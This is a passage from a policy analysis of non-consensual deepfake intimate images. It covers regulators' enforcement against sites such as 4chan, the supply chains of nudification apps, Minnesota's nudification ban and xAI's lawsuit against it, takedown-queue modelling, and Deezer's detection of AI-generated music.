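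The closest legal precedent is FOSTA, the 2018 law that created Section 230's exception for sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertisements stopped operating within two weeks after Congress passed it. According to Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022), the closures had no apparent effect on arrests for prostitution or on violence against women. Within months, advertisements on offshore sites beyond the reach of American law had risen significantly, as had visits to those sites.

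The FOSTA result supports the expectation that users will look for hosts abroad, but the motives differ. Someone who sells sex for a living has to advertise somewhere, whereas a man who watched celebrity fakes out of curiosity can stop. Moving to 4chan would be easy for him, though, because posting there is free and needs no new skill.

The history of MrDeepFakes also suggests that a few months may be too short to judge a ban. After Reddit expelled r/deepfakes, the successor site stayed small for about three years. The ban may have held the community back, or demand may have been low until the tools improved. The ban would have looked like a success in a study that ended after 23 weeks and a failure in one that ended in 2023.

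### Ofcom's attempt to fine 4chan

If users move to hosts that ignore the law, the next step is for a regulator to pursue those hosts. Ofcom's case against 4chan is the clearest test so far of whether that works across borders. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records the steps:

- **April 2025.** Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and got no reply.
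- **June 2025.** It opened a formal investigation.
- **October 2025.** It fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring two requests for information.
- **March 2026.** It imposed penalties of £520,000, made up of £450,000 for failing to check users' ages, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment and £20,000 for defects in the terms of service. It added daily fines of up to £800 in total, which could run until 1 June.

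None of these penalties was for leaving up a particular picture or for running the request board. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered a renewed demand for the £520,000 with an AI-generated picture of a hamster.

4chan is a Delaware company with no establishment in Britain. Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act* sets out Ofcom's position that the Act covers any service with British users, wherever it is based. 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing among other things that the British demands violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 protected the forums. Curcio's *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September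 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, has sovereign immunity.

4chan lost the case, but the opinion helps it. Byrne (2026) points out in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* that the judge said American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties. These remarks were not part of the ruling and are not binding, but they suggest that Ofcom would struggle to collect.

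Ofcom has had little more success with other sites. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter of 6 October from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2 per cent of the total. Most of the 11 are small overseas services, some of which have structured their companies to avoid enforcement. On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts get in the way, "we won't be able to recover that money." According to a report of the hearing quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), four of the sites had blocked visitors from Britain and three were operating as before.

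A site that blocks British visitors no longer breaches British law, and the block helps a British woman whose colleagues might look for her picture there. But the picture stays online for everyone else, including anyone in Britain who uses a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be abroad.

Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment and advertising companies withdraw from it. 4chan could face such an order because Ofcom found its breaches to be continuing. As of 20 October Ofcom had not sought one, and Byrne wrote that his client had already accepted the risk. Ofcom can't seek an order against a site that blocks British visitors and ignores its fine, because an unpaid fine alone isn't grounds for one. Griffiths suggests that Parliament change this and let one order cover copies of a site at new addresses.

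The refusals may be unusual. By Byrne's count, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. He is not a neutral source, but he has no reason to exaggerate how many companies cooperated. The platforms that did not refuse did not necessarily comply, though, and displaced users would be safest on the few that refuse. Byrne is also campaigning for the GRANITE Act, a bill before both houses of Congress that would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

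Criminal law works better when police can find the operator. American authorities seized the domains CFake.com and SOCFake.com under the Take It Down Act. According to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026), CFake held roughly 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, and drew four million views a month. The Americans alerted prosecutors in Paris, and French police arrested the alleged operator, an IT professional in Nice, and found about $64,000 in cryptocurrency from advertising. Nobody has yet published a study of where the site's 200,000 account holders went.

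## Nudification apps: app stores, payments, advertising and model-sharing sites

Seizing a site like CFake removes the fakes it held, but people can still make more, often with nudification apps such as the services the FTC warned in May 2026. These can be websites, phone apps or chat bots, and they rely on large companies that distribute the tools rather than the pictures.

### What an app depends on

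Suppose the man from the earlier example can't run a model himself. He sees an ad on Instagram or searches for "undress app". He installs an app from his phone's app store or opens a website, signs in with his Google account, uploads his colleague's holiday photo and buys credits with a bank card. The app's operator runs an image model on rented servers, and may have downloaded that model from a site where developers share them. Any of the companies that he or the operator relies on could refuse to provide its service without seeing the picture.

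*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the supply chain for synthetic intimate images from more than a hundred sources and sorts its technologies into 11 categories. The map shows which services are involved but not how much each one matters. Some of the underlying studies counted suppliers, including Indicator's July 2025 audit of 85 nudification websites.

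| What the app needs | Main suppliers | How concentrated the supply is |
|---|---|---|
| A place in an app store | Apple, Google | Two stores |
| Hosting and content delivery | Amazon, Cloudflare | 62 of the 85 sites used one or both |
| Simple sign-in | Google | 53 of the 85 sites |
| Search results | Google, Bing, Yahoo | Three engines, all of which led to such apps within the first 20 results |
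| Payments | Card networks, PayPal, cryptocurrencies | A few card networks, but cryptocurrency needs none of them |
| Advertising | Instagram and other social networks | A few large networks, plus unpaid posts anywhere |
| Models | Civitai, Hugging Face, GitHub | A few large sites, plus any file-sharing service |

A supplier that many apps use is a chokepoint only if they can't easily replace it. An operator who loses Google's sign-in button can ask customers for an email address, and one who loses Cloudflare can rent servers elsewhere. MrDeepFakes closed when a service provider withdrew, but it had also lost its data. App stores, advertising and payments are harder to replace because customers already use them.

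### App stores

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported in January 2026 finding 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a woman naked or in a bikini or other minimal clothing. The apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and had earned $117 million. The download figure overstates how many people used them to undress someone, since it includes people who used them only for other things.

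Apple and Google had little financial reason to keep nudification apps in their stores. If they took 30 per cent of the apps' revenue, their highest usual commission, they earned at most about $35 million between them, which is trivial for either company. Meta, by contrast, stood to lose billions if it refused scam ads. Both stores removed dozens of the apps after journalists wrote about them, so the companies had been able to act but had apparently not looked hard enough.

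App stores review apps before listing them, but an operator can submit a nudification app as a photo editor without mentioning undressing. Stores can also pressure general-purpose products that they would hesitate to ban. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok over sexualised deepfakes. An app that loses its listing can still reach phone users through a website, but it loses those who would have found it in the store.

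### Advertising and unpaid promotion

A nudification app can depend heavily on a single advertising company. Alexios Mantzarlis, a co-founder of Indicator, counted more than 8,000 ads for one such app, CrushAI, on Meta's services in the first two weeks of 2025, and estimated that its websites got about 90 per cent of their visitors from Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline, the company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising. Meta said the company had repeatedly got round its review after Meta removed its ads.

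CrushAI got nine in ten of its visitors from Meta and couldn't easily survive without them, so advertising was a chokepoint. But Meta sued only one advertiser, and only after selling the ads. In its audit the following month, Indicator found that nudification sites were still reaching millions of people. Verifying advertisers, as Taiwan required for scam ads, would make it harder for a banned company to return under a new name.

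Nudification apps also spread without paid ads. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, collected 78,308 posts and comments made between June and November 2025 on six Reddit forums about AI-made sexual content. Of these, 3,683 mentioned one of 54 commercial nudification apps, and two-thirds of those included a referral link, which gives the poster free credits when someone else signs up or buys. One thread drew more than 380 replies containing such links. The forums had not banned any of the ten busiest promoters, but banning the busiest accounts would achieve little because most promoters posted on only a few days.

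The rewards seem to have driven much of this activity. In October 2025 the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel credits, and mentions of it fell sharply. Most of the remaining posts were complaints about lost credits. The operator made that change for its own reasons, and some users moved to other apps. Reddit could have a similar effect by blocking the apps' referral links, which software can recognise far more easily than fake nudes.

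### Payments as the narrow point

The classic evidence for payments as a chokepoint comes from research on spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues collected three months of spam email, traced the websites it advertised and placed more than 100 orders to find out which banks took the money. The sellers used huge numbers of web addresses and many hosts, but a handful of banks handled payments for 95 per cent of the medicines, replica goods and software advertised in the spam.

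Closing merchant accounts threatened the whole business, while blocking web addresses was a nuisance, because a bank is harder to replace than an address. A spammer can buy a new address in minutes for a few dollars. A seller who loses a bank has to find another that will accept the trade, and then wait for it to open an account.

Nudification apps are similar businesses, and Indicator put their revenue at more than $36 million. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay to cut off sellers of these tools. Some sellers displayed the payment companies' logos on their pages. A payment company only has to know what the merchant sells, not whether a woman consented to a picture, so it is much closer to Kraakman's bouncer than a social network is. The sums are also too small to give it much reason to resist cutting these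 sellers off.

The result applies less well to nudification apps in two respects. Some apps accept cryptocurrency, though this deters teenagers who have a bank card but no crypto account. More importantly, cutting off card payments doesn't affect people who use free tools. Let *p* be the share of fakes made with paid services, and *s* the share of those that people would still make if cards stopped working. Cutting off cards then prevents *p*(1 − *s*) of all fakes. If *p* is 60 per cent and *s* is 25 per cent, it prevents 45 per cent. If *p* is 10 per cent, as it may be among people who run their own models, and *s* is still 25 per cent, it prevents under 8 per cent. Nobody has measured either number, so the case for cutting off payments rests on the reasonable guess that most people who make a fake of someone they know want an easy app.

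Payment companies can also restrict too much. In July 2025 itch.io, an online shop for independent games, hid its adult games, most of them lawful, from search after campaigners put pressure on payment companies. A developer who loses sales this way has no statutory right to the explanation or appeal that the Digital Services Act gives users of a social network. The risk is much smaller if a payment company refuses only services that undress people in photos than if it refuses sexual material in general.

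### What happened after Civitai removed models of real people

Many of the customised image models shared on Civitai are adapters, small add-on files trained on photos of one person so that a general model can reproduce that person's likeness. Researchers cited by Ding and colleagues found almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants, most of them sexual, on Civitai and Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site.

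In spring 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned all content based on the likeness of real people. It cited new regulation in the United States and Europe as part of the reason, and 404 Media reported that payment companies had also been pressing it to change. If that pressure contributed to the ban, it affected even files that users downloaded for free, because Civitai still needed to charge its members for other things.

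According to 404 Media, users responded by re-uploading more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. If that figure is comparable with the 35,000, about one in seven reappeared there. On 4chan, Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in mentions of models and other resources in July and August, which they suggest may reflect users moving there from Civitai. Their data start on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with earlier levels or show that the ban caused it.

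The same forum data suggest that the ban also made celebrity models somewhat harder to get. In July, one user complained that people now had to make private models of celebrities, and that he could not find models of two women he named. Regulars posted guides in every new thread, with links to 156 adapters for 141 female celebrities and no men. Users shared these adapters directly with one another rather than through a central site. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the researchers published. People who know where to look can still get these files, but casual visitors to popular sites no longer find them.

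### Volunteers and models that anyone can run

Duties on developers have limited effect when people can download the models, and this problem predates large image models. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, describe face-swapping software that independent programmers have published since 2017, and nearly 200 nudification programs built on it. The programmers trained the face-swapping software on small collections of pictures, so no large developer was involved.

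The usual safeguards work poorly on nudification apps. Blocking certain words in requests does nothing if the user uploads a photo without typing anything. Labels don't help much either, since many of these tools already mark their output as fake, and a picture can humiliate a woman even if everyone knows it is fake. Filtering known illegal pictures out of training data works better for child abuse material than for images of adults, because there is no reviewed list of those like NCMEC's. Ding and Suresh conclude that such measures assume a trustworthy tool and a malicious user, whereas these developers built the tool for abuse.

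Even when a company has a duty, regulators may not know which company to pursue. Nudification apps don't disclose which models they run, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced those models. A victim could find the app that made her picture without learning whose model it used.

People also need to learn how to use downloaded models, and volunteers teach them. Medeiros and colleagues classed only 1.3 per cent of 282,154 posts on one 4chan board as teaching, which meant sharing guides or answering technical questions. They could track only the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 71 first took part in some other way and later began posting fakes, and 40 of them (56 per cent) had dealt with a teacher before doing so.

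The figure is weak support for the team's suggestion of disrupting the teachers, because it has no comparison with named users who dealt with a teacher and never made a fake. People who have already decided to learn are also the most likely to ask for help, and named users wrote fewer than 5 per cent of the posts. The evidence on demand is better. The team found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for someone else to make a picture got one in reply, though it may have missed some answers because its software read only text. Most people who want a fake must therefore either learn to make it or use an app.

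Developers have some influence even over this skilled group. Grok, which its owner runs and can change for everyone, accounted for 12.9 per cent of model mentions on the board, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. A duty on developers can make the easiest tools safer. The remaining tools would be left to people willing to spend time learning them, who are probably a small minority of those who would use a tool that required no skill.

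### Laws against the tool

Most American laws on synthetic intimate images punish people who make or share them. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly covered technology companies. Two of those, in California and New York, concern the platforms that carry the images. Texas made owners of nudification sites and apps liable for damages to the people depicted, according to Fortune (2026).

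Suing the users is often a poor substitute. Shane Vogt, a lawyer who is suing a nudification app under existing federal law, told Indicator that he had first sued its users, partly to learn what had happened to his client's pictures. Because the claims involved child abuse images, the users invoked their right not to incriminate themselves, and he learned very little from them.

Laws that do target the tool differ in what makes someone liable:

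| Law | Who is liable | What makes them liable |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, 2025 | Anyone who knowingly makes, holds or distributes the tool | Its purpose is to make the banned material |
| Arkansas, 2025 | The provider or developer of an image generator | Someone made a deepfake with it and it lacked reasonable safeguards |
| European Union, from December 2026 | Companies that put an AI system on the market | It exists to make such images, or lacks reasonable safety measures |
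| Minnesota, 2026 | Whoever owns or controls a site, app or program | A user can nudify someone with it |

A test based on purpose covers an app that advertises undressing but not Grok, which has many other uses. Britain chose that test in January 2026, when the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government would use its Crime and Policing Bill to ban companies from supplying tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. A test based on safeguards also covers general products, but a court must decide whether the safeguards were reasonable. Minnesota's test considers only what a tool produces, regardless of its purpose or safeguards.

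The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines nudifying as producing an image that shows an intimate part absent from the original, so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the individual shown. Violators face a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The law also bans advertising such services. It exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill, which excludes ordinary photo-editing software and probably much of what 4chan users run at home.

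The bill grew out of a case in which one man used social media pictures of over 80 women he knew to make sexual fakes. One of the women, Jessica Guistolise, told legislators that for weeks she had been afraid to leave her house, and that she would have to mention the images when she applied for jobs because she didn't know where they were.

### xAI's challenge

Minnesota lawmakers passed the state's nudification ban by 197 votes to 1. On 27 July 2026, five days before it took effect, xAI sued, calling it "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression", The Next Web (2026) reported. The US Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). In September a district judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On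 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That order doesn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

The arguments are set out in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which answers the company's objections in turn:

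- **Pictures without nudity.** xAI says the law covers images that show no nudity. The state replies that the harm lies in showing a part of the body that the person chose to cover. A swimmer photographed in trunks has made that choice, and a man in a suit whom software puts into trunks has not. On this reading the law would reach many of the bikini pictures that the Take It Down Act leaves out.
- **Satire, art and medicine.** xAI says the law has no exception for them. The state replies that it bans a way of making pictures and not the pictures, so a satirist can use Photoshop, and that no reasonable person would take a parody for real.
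- **Consent.** The law has no exception for people who agree. The state replies that a consenting adult can simply take a nude photo.
- **Liability without knowledge.** A company can break the law even if it forbids nudification and tries to prevent it. The state replies that xAI evidently knows how to spot misuse, since it says that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to NCMEC.
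- **Existing laws.** xAI says laws against sharing such pictures are enough. The state calls these "downstream fixes", because someone must first find the picture, and compares them to setting out buckets instead of stopping a leak.

The state's last reply is its best. Takedown doesn't help when the victim never finds the picture, and xAI's own figures show how much abuse continued while the other laws were in force. But the comparison with a leak makes the ban seem more effective than it is, because blocking one source leaves the downloadable models available.

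Its replies on satire and consent are weaker. If the realism test exempts all parody, satirists don't need to turn to Photoshop, and if it doesn't, the law restricts some satire. An exception for consent would do victims little harm, provided that the company had to prove consent. Liability without knowledge is the most serious problem for a careful developer. Suppose a service edits a million photos of people a day and its safeguards fail once in a million. If all its users were in Minnesota, it would break the law once a day and face penalties of up to $182.5 million a year. A court would probably impose far less, but a company can't plan on that, and the cheapest response is to stop editing photos of people. The EU's requirement of reasonable safety measures avoids this problem but leaves room for arguments about what is reasonable.

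The state also took a risk in arguing that xAI has no free-speech interest of its own. It said Grok's image tool only helps users create content and cited *Dyroff*, the Section 230 ruling on neutral tools. That argument helps the state against a First Amendment claim, but it would also help xAI claim Section 230 immunity as a mere carrier of its users' pictures. By its terms, Minnesota's law leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a court may still have to decide who made the picture.

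## How cheaper generation changes the load on a takedown system

While the courts decide whether Minnesota can ban nudification tools, hosts have to deal with whatever generators produce. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate that specialised text-to-video services will make between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026, about 3.8 billion of them on Grok Imagine, xAI's video tool. In a growth scenario that they call deliberately modest, the number rises almost thirteenfold by 2030. Few of these videos are unlawful, and many never reach a public host, but making one costs far less than checking one. Each takes about 100 watt-hours, including training and idle machines, which costs one cent at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, plus the cost of hardware. A moderator on $20 an hour who spends five minutes on a report costs $1.67.

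### Views before and after the report

An illustrative model, with invented numbers, helps to show what cheap generation does to a takedown system. Let *N* be the number of unlawful fakes on a service, *v* the views each gets per hour, *b* the hours before anyone reports it, and *r* the hours from report to removal. Total exposure is then roughly

*N* × *v* × (*b* + *r*)

Suppose 1,000 fakes each get 10 views an hour, and victims take 66 hours to find and report them, as in the example of the fake posted on a Friday evening.

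| Case | Hours before report | Hours to removal | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour deadline | 66 | 48 | 1,140,000 |
| Three-hour deadline | 66 | 3 | 690,000 |
| Instant removal on report | 66 | 0 | 660,000 |
| Three-hour deadline, twice as many fakes | 66 | 3 | 1,380,000 |
| 48-hour deadline, earlier reports | 12 | 48 | 600,000 |

A deadline shortens only *r*, the time from report to removal. Cutting the deadline from 48 hours to three reduces views by 39 per cent, but a 65 per cent rise in the number of fakes cancels that reduction. Reporting fakes earlier under the 48-hour deadline reduces views more than removing them instantly after late reports.

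The table overstates the benefit of short deadlines because it spreads views evenly over time, and most posts get their views early. Suppose a post has had a share 1 − e^(−*t*/24) of its eventual views after *t* hours. If someone reports it after 66 hours, it has had 94 per cent of those views, and a three-hour deadline prevents only about 5 per cent of the views that a 48-hour deadline allows. If someone reports it after 12 hours, the three-hour deadline prevents about half. Fast removal therefore prevents a much larger share of views on a service where people also find fakes quickly.

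Synthetic material seems to take slightly longer to find. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers more than 150,000 pairs of X posts and Community Notes, the corrections that users write under misleading posts. The median AI-generated video got its first note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for a real video with a false caption. The gap for images was similar. A note is not a removal request, and the data leave out posts that nobody challenged, so the true delay is probably longer. Even if a report came after 11.3 hours, a fake removed at a three-hour deadline would have spent about four-fifths of its time online before anyone reported it.

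Cheaper generation also multiplies the reports each victim has to file. If there are *n* pictures of her and matching software recognises a share *m* of the others once she has reported one, she needs about 1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *m*) reports. She would need about two for ten resized copies of one file, with *m* at 0.9, but about ten for ten newly generated variants, where *m* is close to zero. At 20 minutes to find and report each variant, she spends more than three hours on pictures that took a few minutes to make. A host could search for her face instead of the picture, but it would have to run facial recognition on everyone's uploads.

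### The review queue

Large platforms can't have people review every post. By 2021, when Facebook had thousands of reviewers and platforms of its size handled billions of posts a day, its researchers were treating human review as a queueing problem (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, *QUEST*). Software now removes clear violations and sends doubtful items to people.

Suppose a smaller host has 150 reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reports, at five minutes per report. Together they can handle *K* = 10,800 reports a day. The host receives *A* = 10,000 a day, of which 600 concern lawful material, a share close to the abuse rate on YouTube's open copyright form. If *A* rises above *K*, the queue grows by *A* − *K* a day, and after *d* days a new report waits *d*(*A* − *K*)/*K* days. Cheap generation could double the number of genuine reports, and software that writes and sends reports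 could raise the number of false ones from 600 to 20,000 a day.

| Case | Genuine reports a day | False reports a day | Daily growth in backlog | When new reports start to miss a 48-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9,400 | 600 | none | never |
| Cheap fakes | 18,800 | 600 | 8,600 | after 60 hours |
| Cheap reports | 9,400 | 20,000 | 18,600 | after 28 hours |
| Both | 18,800 | 20,000 | 28,000 | after 19 hours |

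With a three-hour deadline, the host in the last row starts to miss it after little more than an hour.

Checking every report in the last row would take 539 reviewers. Hiring the extra 389 would cost about $23 million a year at $20 an hour for an eight-hour day. Deleting everything on request costs almost nothing and is also legally safer under the Take It Down Act. A host that did this would delete 20,000 lawful items a day along with 18,800 unlawful ones. It would also encourage more false reports, since every one would succeed.

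Software can also review reports. If it settled 70 per cent of them, people would still have 11,640 a day to review in the last row, slightly more than they could handle, while the queue in the second row would disappear. But software can't judge consent, and some disputes take a person much longer than five minutes. For example, Automattic receives demands from lawyers and private individuals who cite European data protection law or the Digital Services Act to get alleged defamation removed, and reviewers often have to decide whether a statement is opinion or fact.

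A host could also give priority to senders with a good record. That works for film studios, which send notices every day, but a woman reporting a fake of herself for the first time has no record and would wait behind them.

The numbers in the table are guesses, and no host has published enough data to replace them. The nearest evidence of overload comes from American child abuse investigators, who told a New Mexico court that most alerts from Meta's platforms lacked essential evidence and took time away from real cases, according to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*.

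The order in which reviewers see items also matters. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, measure the harm from delay by the views an item collects while it waits, in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025). They describe three ranking methods in use, which order items by the probability of a violation, by that probability times recent views, or by that probability times predicted future views. Their own method sometimes delays review briefly to see whether an item becomes popular, so that reviewers don't spend time on posts few people will see. In simulations with real YouTube view counts and invented violation rates, it achieved the same reduction in harmful views with 11 to 20 per cent fewer reviewer hours.

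That saving is large for a company with tens of thousands of reviewers, but it wouldn't close the gap in the last row. Ranking by views also puts some victims at the back of the queue. A fake nude that is 90 per cent likely to break the rules and will reach 30 classmates scores 27 (0.9 × 30). A political clip that is 5 per cent likely to break them and will reach 10,000 people scores 500 (0.05 × 10,000), so the reviewer sees the clip first. The host could correct this by giving intimate images a much higher weight or a separate queue.

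### Whether more items mean more views

So far the model has assumed that each new fake gets as many views as the last. But people have limited viewing time, so extra items may mostly compete with each other. If total views stay fixed, doubling *N* halves *v* and exposure doesn't change.

This is the main reason to doubt that cheap generation will make propaganda much more effective. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about disinformation in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

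Evidence from X complicates the idea that a flood of fakes would go unseen. Chrysidis and colleagues defined a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1 per cent for that month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all the misleading image posts in the data, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times. Fakes were therefore more likely to go viral than the average misleading post. But the comparison covers only posts that drew a note. It also compares proportions, so fakes could be taking attention from real photos with false captions, which still made up 60 per cent of the image posts, without adding to the total amount of misleading content that people see.

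### Deezer's generated music

Music streaming shows the effect of volume more clearly, because the French service Deezer publishes figures for both uploads and listening. AI-generated tracks made up about 10 per cent of its daily uploads in January 2025 and 18 per cent that April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). In October 2026, Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) put them at nearly 90,000 a day, or more than half of uploads on peak days. They accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

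Bots did most of that listening. Fraudsters upload tracks, have bots play them and collect a share of the royalties. Cheap generation lets them spread the plays over thousands of tracks so that none stands out. In 2025 Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of streams of AI-generated tracks to be fraudulent. If that rate held throughout, real listeners playing these tracks accounted for less than half of one per cent of all Deezer streams.

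Most of this fraud, however, uses music that is not AI-generated. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if AI-generated tracks had 3 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, they would account for less than a third of the fraud.

Deezer finds the tracks by looking for traces that generators leave in the sound, usually too faint to hear. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained an early detector. A music generator typically ends with a decoder, which turns a compressed code into sound. The team passed each of 25,000 real tracks through nine decoder settings, producing copies with the same music but different traces. The detector could therefore learn only the traces,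 and it classified 99.8 per cent of test tracks correctly.

A simple change to the audio, shifting its pitch by up to two semitones, cut the detector's accuracy to 66.6 per cent and made it mistake almost all the output of several decoders for real music. The detector also missed nearly everything from families of decoder it had not been trained on. Further training restored the scores, but the researchers expect that new generators and tricks will always appear. They suggest that regulating large technology companies might work better than trying to detect their output afterwards.

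Deezer says its system misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 genuine ones. With half of uploads AI-generated, nearly every flag would be right, unlike in the example where synthetic uploads are rare. These are Deezer's own figures, and it sells the detector to others. Its counts also leave out any AI-generated tracks the detector misses, so the true shares of uploads and streams that are AI-generated could both be higher.

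Once Deezer detects an AI-generated track, it labels the album and keeps the track out of automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments, and in July 2026 it said it would delete AI-generated tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. Demotion keeps the tracks away from listeners but doesn't stop bots, which play whatever their owners choose. Refusing to pay for fraudulent streams removes the bot owners' reason to upload.

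The low listening share doesn't isolate the effect of limited attention. Deezer attributes it to demotion, and a new track would get few plays anyway because it competes with decades of older music. Tastes may also play a part. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports a survey by the data company Luminate that found interest in AI music falling.

Deezer (2026) gives a hint of what happens without demotion. It checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined in October, many of them from other services, and nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track. In the accompanying survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. Because one track in a large collection was enough to count, the playlist figure shows that the music reaches people elsewhere, but not how much they play it.

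Deezer's results are good evidence that a host can keep a large volume of uploads from gaining a large audience if it recognises the material and controls what it recommends. Deezer also decides which plays earn money. A forum whose members come looking for fakes has none of these advantages, and would have little interest in using them if it did.

### Harms that need only a few viewers

A false propaganda clip has to reach many voters to move an election, and a streaming fraudster needs many plays to earn much. Limited attention therefore helps the host, which can reduce these harms by showing the material to fewer people or refusing to count its plays, even if it never deletes every copy.

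Intimate images and extortion need only a few viewers who know the victim to do harm, as at the school in Westfield. Suppose 1,000 people each make a fake nude of a different woman they know and show it to 30 classmates or colleagues. The images would get 30,000 views in total, less than a thousandth of what a single fake of Taylor Swift drew on X, but 1,000 women would be harmed. Competition for attention doesn't protect them, because people will look at a picture of someone they know no matter what else is in their feed. The harm grows with the number of victims, which cheaper generation directly increases.

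Demotion helps these women very little, because a post with 30 views is already almost invisible to everyone else. Total views are also a poor measure of progress. A host could halve the views of intimate fakes by quickly removing a few viral pictures of celebrities, while the number of women whose colleagues had seen a fake of them kept rising.

A man who sends a woman a fake picture of herself to extort money may never post it, so no host has anything to remove and no takedown deadline starts. Because he sent her the picture, she can register it with StopNCII, but the registration won't cover any other fakes he generates.
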